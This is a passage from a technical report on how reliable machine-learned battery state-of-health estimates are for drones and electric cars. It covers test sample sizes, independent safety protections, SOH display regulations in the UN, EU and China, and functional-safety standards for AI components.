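Bogaert and de Pater tested seven cells. Severson's dataset has 124, and the 2.4% figure applies only if developers use all of them for testing and none for training. To support a rate of one in 1,000, developers need about 3,000 cells if the test produces no dangerous overestimates, and about 4,700 if it produces one.

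The drone's risk of 0.006% is extrapolated from an RMSE, and nobody has measured it. It assumes that forecast errors still follow a normal distribution almost four standard deviations from the mean, where a test on a hundred cells contains practically no data. Confirming it would require testing about 49,000 cells.

A laboratory that can cycle 100 cells at once and needs six months for each batch would take 15 years to age 3,000 cells. More flights with the same batteries would do little to shorten this time, and a change of supplier or flight profile can make much of the evidence irrelevant.

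### Protections that do not rely on the estimate

Since direct testing can rarely establish a very low failure rate, an operator needs protections that still work when the estimate is wrong. The most basic are the BMS's limits on voltage, current and temperature. They depend on present measurements, so they apply to a battery at 60% SOH even if a model estimates 80%.

The right response when a battery reaches a limit depends on the vehicle. A car can lose power and roll to the side of the road, but cutting a drone's power in flight causes a crash. A drone therefore needs an earlier warning, such as an order to land when the voltage at cruising power falls to a level that still leaves enough energy for the descent. This warning can detect during the flight that a battery has less energy than expected, but it will not detect a small internal short circuit, which may hardly affect the voltage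 under load.

An energy reserve gives the drone time to respond. Suppose its pack held 100 watt-hours when new, the route uses 60 and the operator requires another 15 in reserve, so the pack needs an SOH of at least 75%. If the true SOH is 72%, the drone lands with 12 watt-hours left. It would run out completely only if the SOH were below 60%, which would mean the estimate was more than 18 points too high. Even with the heavier-tailed errors and the larger RMSE, the chance of that is about 0.02%, compared with 2.5% for cutting into the reserve. But headwinds and cold can also use up the 15 watt-hours, so the operator cannot count all of them as protection against a wrong estimate.

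Periodic capacity tests limit how long an overestimate can last. A battery that fades by 0.02 percentage points per cycle loses one point in 50 cycles. If it passes a knee and fades ten times as fast, it loses ten points in the same number of cycles. A test interval that is safe for a young battery can therefore be too long for an old one.

The operator also needs a fallback for charges that the software flags as unfamiliar. One option is to ignore the model and subtract the fastest plausible fade from the last capacity test. If the test gave 82% forty cycles ago and the fastest fade in comparable batteries is 0.2 percentage points per cycle, the fallback estimate is 74%. The drone stays on the ground until someone measures the capacity again. The fallback helps only when the flag detects an unfamiliar charge, and Bogaert and de Pater's flag missed most charges in the last tenth of the cells'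 lives.

Using several protections together also reduces the evidence needed for each one. Suppose the estimate is dangerously high for one battery in ten, and the in-flight voltage warning fails once in 100 times it is needed. If the two fail independently, both fail in one case in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, developers could support those two rates with about 30 cells and 300 trials of the warning, far fewer than the 3,000 cells needed to show the same failure rate for the estimate alone.

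The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the two protections fail independently. A voltage sensor that reads too high can both make a battery look healthier than it is and delay the warning. If one in 20 of the dangerous overestimates has a shared cause like this, the chance that both protections fail rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%. A separate sensor for the warning would remove this cause, but not others such as extreme cold.

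### Rules on displayed battery health

The most detailed legal requirements for the accuracy of an SOH figure concern the value an electric car shows its owner. They are based on United Nations Global Technical Regulation No. 22 (GTR 22), which countries apply through their own laws. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, outlines the main provisions in *GTR 22*. Manufacturers must fit a monitor for the state of certified energy, which is the battery's usable energy as a percentage of its certified energy when new. Passenger cars must retain 80% for five years or 100,000 kilometres, and 70% for eight years or 160,000 kilometres.

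The European Union has included these rules in Euro 7, its law on vehicle emissions and battery durability. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1764* (2026), they apply to new types of electric and plug-in hybrid cars and vans from 29 November 2026, and to all new vehicles in these categories a year later. Small manufacturers have more time. The EU sets its own retention minimums and takes the accuracy test from UN Regulation No. 83.

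UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 83 de las Naciones Unidas* (2026), the Spanish edition of that regulation from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, sets out the test. The manufacturer takes between three and 16 properly maintained cars of one family. It reads each car's display, measures the usable energy and calculates the displayed value minus the measured one. With m as the mean of these differences and s as their standard deviation, the family

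- passes if m ≤ 5 − a × s;
- fails if m > 5 + b × s;
- needs another car if m lies in between.

With three cars, the factors a and b are 2.12 and 1.25. Both fall to zero with 16 cars, so the result is always settled by the sixteenth. If three cars give readings that are 1, 3 and 5 points too high, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2. The limits are then 0.8 and 7.5, and because the mean lies between them, the manufacturer has to test a fourth car.

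A family can fail only for overestimates, which suits both safety and consumer purposes. But the result depends on the average error. If eight of 16 cars read ten points too high and the other eight read five points too low, the mean error is 2.5 points and the family can pass, even though the owners of the first eight cars would be badly misled.

*Experimental Application of the Global Technical Regulation on In-Vehicle Battery Durability*, a 2023 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, illustrates the tolerance using tests of one electric car that was more than six years old but had covered only 9,050 kilometres. The car's own data gave an SOH of 78%, while the measured value was 73.4%. Three identical cars with this 4.6-point difference would pass. The researchers also simulated families of cars whose values varied around these two, and about 65% of the families had passed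 by the sixteenth car. The tested car predated the regulation, so the result does not show how accurate newer displays are.

With the same figures, the drone would be grounded, because it needs an SOH of 75% and a battery displaying 78% would have a true SOH of 73.4%. If a model had a constant bias of 4.6 points and the same scatter as the more accurate network above, the true SOH would be below 75% in 98% of cases where the model estimated 78%.

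A further check, for durability, uses the displayed readings. At least 90% of them, normally from 500 or more cars, must be above the minimum. A battery at 75% can therefore count as 80% if its display reads five points high, although the manufacturer must first pass the accuracy test or correct the fault. Families with fewer than 5,000 cars a year are normally exempt from the accuracy test. The regulation does not yet set an accuracy limit for the remaining-range monitor.

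Park and colleagues criticise the EU Battery Regulation and California's durability rules for assuming that reported SOH is meaningful. The test in Regulation No. 83 partly addresses this criticism because it compares the displayed SOH with a measured value. Regulators are also working on a way to mark figures that lack recent support. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposed "readiness status" for GTR 22 that indicates whether conditions have been sufficient to calculate SOH accurately. For drivers, this status would work much like a warning that an estimate is unreliable. A later working draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR 22* (2026), includes the status and would also require manufacturers to give owners a procedure for updating the figure.

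Since 18 August 2024, the European Union's Battery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1542* (2023), has required the BMS of an electric vehicle, a light means of transport such as an electric bicycle, or a stationary storage system to hold up-to-date data on SOH and expected lifetime. EUROBAT (2025), an industry association, quotes the requirement from Article 14(1). That paragraph sets no limit on the error of these data and does not list drone or aircraft batteries.

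Cars must provide the state of certified energy, according to IGARR's *EU* (2024), a guide to the regulation. Storage systems and light vehicles must provide the remaining capacity and the change in self-discharge, plus power capability, efficiency and resistance where possible. Self-discharge is the most relevant of these to fire because it can reveal an internal short circuit. The regulation covers the safety of stationary storage separately, through the tests in its Annex V. These check how batteries respond to foreseeable misuse, according to *Batteries Regulation EU 2023/1542*, a summary by the consultancy Conformance.

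China separates the two subjects even more clearly. Its standard GB/T 46991.1-2025 covers battery durability in light vehicles, and Internet Info Agency's *New National Standard for EV Battery Durability Takes Effect* (2 August 2026) reported that it was in force. The displayed energy health may deviate by at most 5%. According to Battery-Tech's *New China Standard Limits EV Battery Health Errors to 5%* (2026), batteries should retain 82% after five years, 75% after eight and 70% after ten. Some reports describe the display as mandatory, but MarkLines' *China implements new national standard for EV power battery durability* lists the standard as recommended. China's fire rule, by contrast, is compulsory. Ngo's *China mandates ‘No fire, no explosion’ safety rule for EV batteries* (2025) reports that it applies from 1 July 2026 and that car models approved earlier have until July 2027 to comply.

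A tolerance of five points is reasonable for someone buying a used car. If the car had a range of 400 kilometres when new, a five-point error amounts to about 20 kilometres. Passing the test shows that the display is roughly right on average for a family of cars, but not how often it is wrong by ten points, whether a cell contains a defect, or whether the same algorithm would work in a drone.

### Standards for safety-related software

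Safety engineering standards start from the hazard. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when electronic systems malfunction. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the driver could control it. The ratings run from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development and testing.

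At level D, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours. By the 3/n rule, confirming this by direct testing would take 300 million hours without a failure, so engineers instead calculate the rate from data on individual components. The target does not cover a neural network's prediction errors, which can occur even when all the hardware works.

A manufacturer can often keep an SOH model out of the most demanding safety category by assigning the safety task to a simpler mechanism. If a separate voltage cut-off prevents overcharging, a wrong SOH estimate need not create a hazard, provided that it cannot disable or loosen the cut-off. If the BMS raises the charging current because the estimated SOH is high, however, the estimate affects a hazard directly and needs its own safety evidence.

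ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers who follow it define the conditions that a system must handle, show that the training and test data cover them, argue from evidence that the remaining errors are tolerable, and monitor the system after release. It sets no general accuracy threshold for counting an SOH model as safe.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar approach in its guidance on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024. EASA sorts applications by how much authority people keep. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems team up with one, and level 3 systems act with more autonomy. An SOH figure that a flight planner reads and can overrule would probably belong to level 1, while software that decides on its own whether a drone takes off would rank higher. Developers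 also have to define the operational design domain (the conditions in which the model may be used) and detect when inputs fall outside it. For a drone battery, these conditions would include temperature, flight profile, cell type and age.

Under any of these documents, a low RMSE on held-out cells could support one step of a safety argument. The developers would still have to show that the test cells represent the batteries in service, that large overestimates of state of health are rare enough, and that another protection limits the harm when one occurs.

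### The case for using learned estimates anyway

An operator who rejects learned estimates still faces uncertainty, because the alternatives also err. Park and colleagues found that the SOH displayed by cars was only weakly related to measured capacity in most of the models they studied. Replacing batteries by mileage is no better. In the same study, mileage explained at most 28% of the variation in an energy-based measure of health, and practically none on three of the five vehicle platforms. A capacity test is much more accurate at the time it is done, but the result goes out of date as the battery ages.

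Using a learned estimate is easiest to justify if it can only make the operator more cautious. Under this rule, the operator could ground a drone or run a capacity test because of a low estimate, but would not use a high one to extend a flight, postpone a scheduled test or loosen a charging limit. An overestimate then leaves the operator no worse off than before, and an underestimate wastes some time.

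Suppose a fleet has 1,000 packs, and 20 have fallen below 75% since their last annual test. Without a model, all 20 stay in service until the next test. A model that flags 15 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the healthy packs would prompt 44 extra tests and leave five weak packs in service. If the fleet then changes its flight profile and the model no longer flags any weak packs, all 20 stay in service, as they would without the model. The benefit is modest, but it does not require an error below one percentage point or perfect coverage.

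The annual tests would also produce evidence that laboratories lack, because each one compares the estimate with the measured capacity of a battery in real use. An operator with 1,000 packs could collect 3,000 comparisons in three years. These would not all be independent, because each pack appears three times, but they would cover the fleet's own climate, flights and cells. The operator could use them to measure the estimate's bias near the 75% threshold and correct the lower bound.

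This arrangement reduces risk only if the other protections stay in place. An operator who sees accurate estimates for two years may drop the annual test or shrink the reserve. The five packs that the model missed would then stay in service with no other safeguard. Owners of recalled Jaguar I-Pace cars made a similar mistake when they believed that the new diagnostic software protected them. An operator can guard against this by setting the test schedule and minimum reserve before introducing the model, and by requiring separate evidence for any later reduction.
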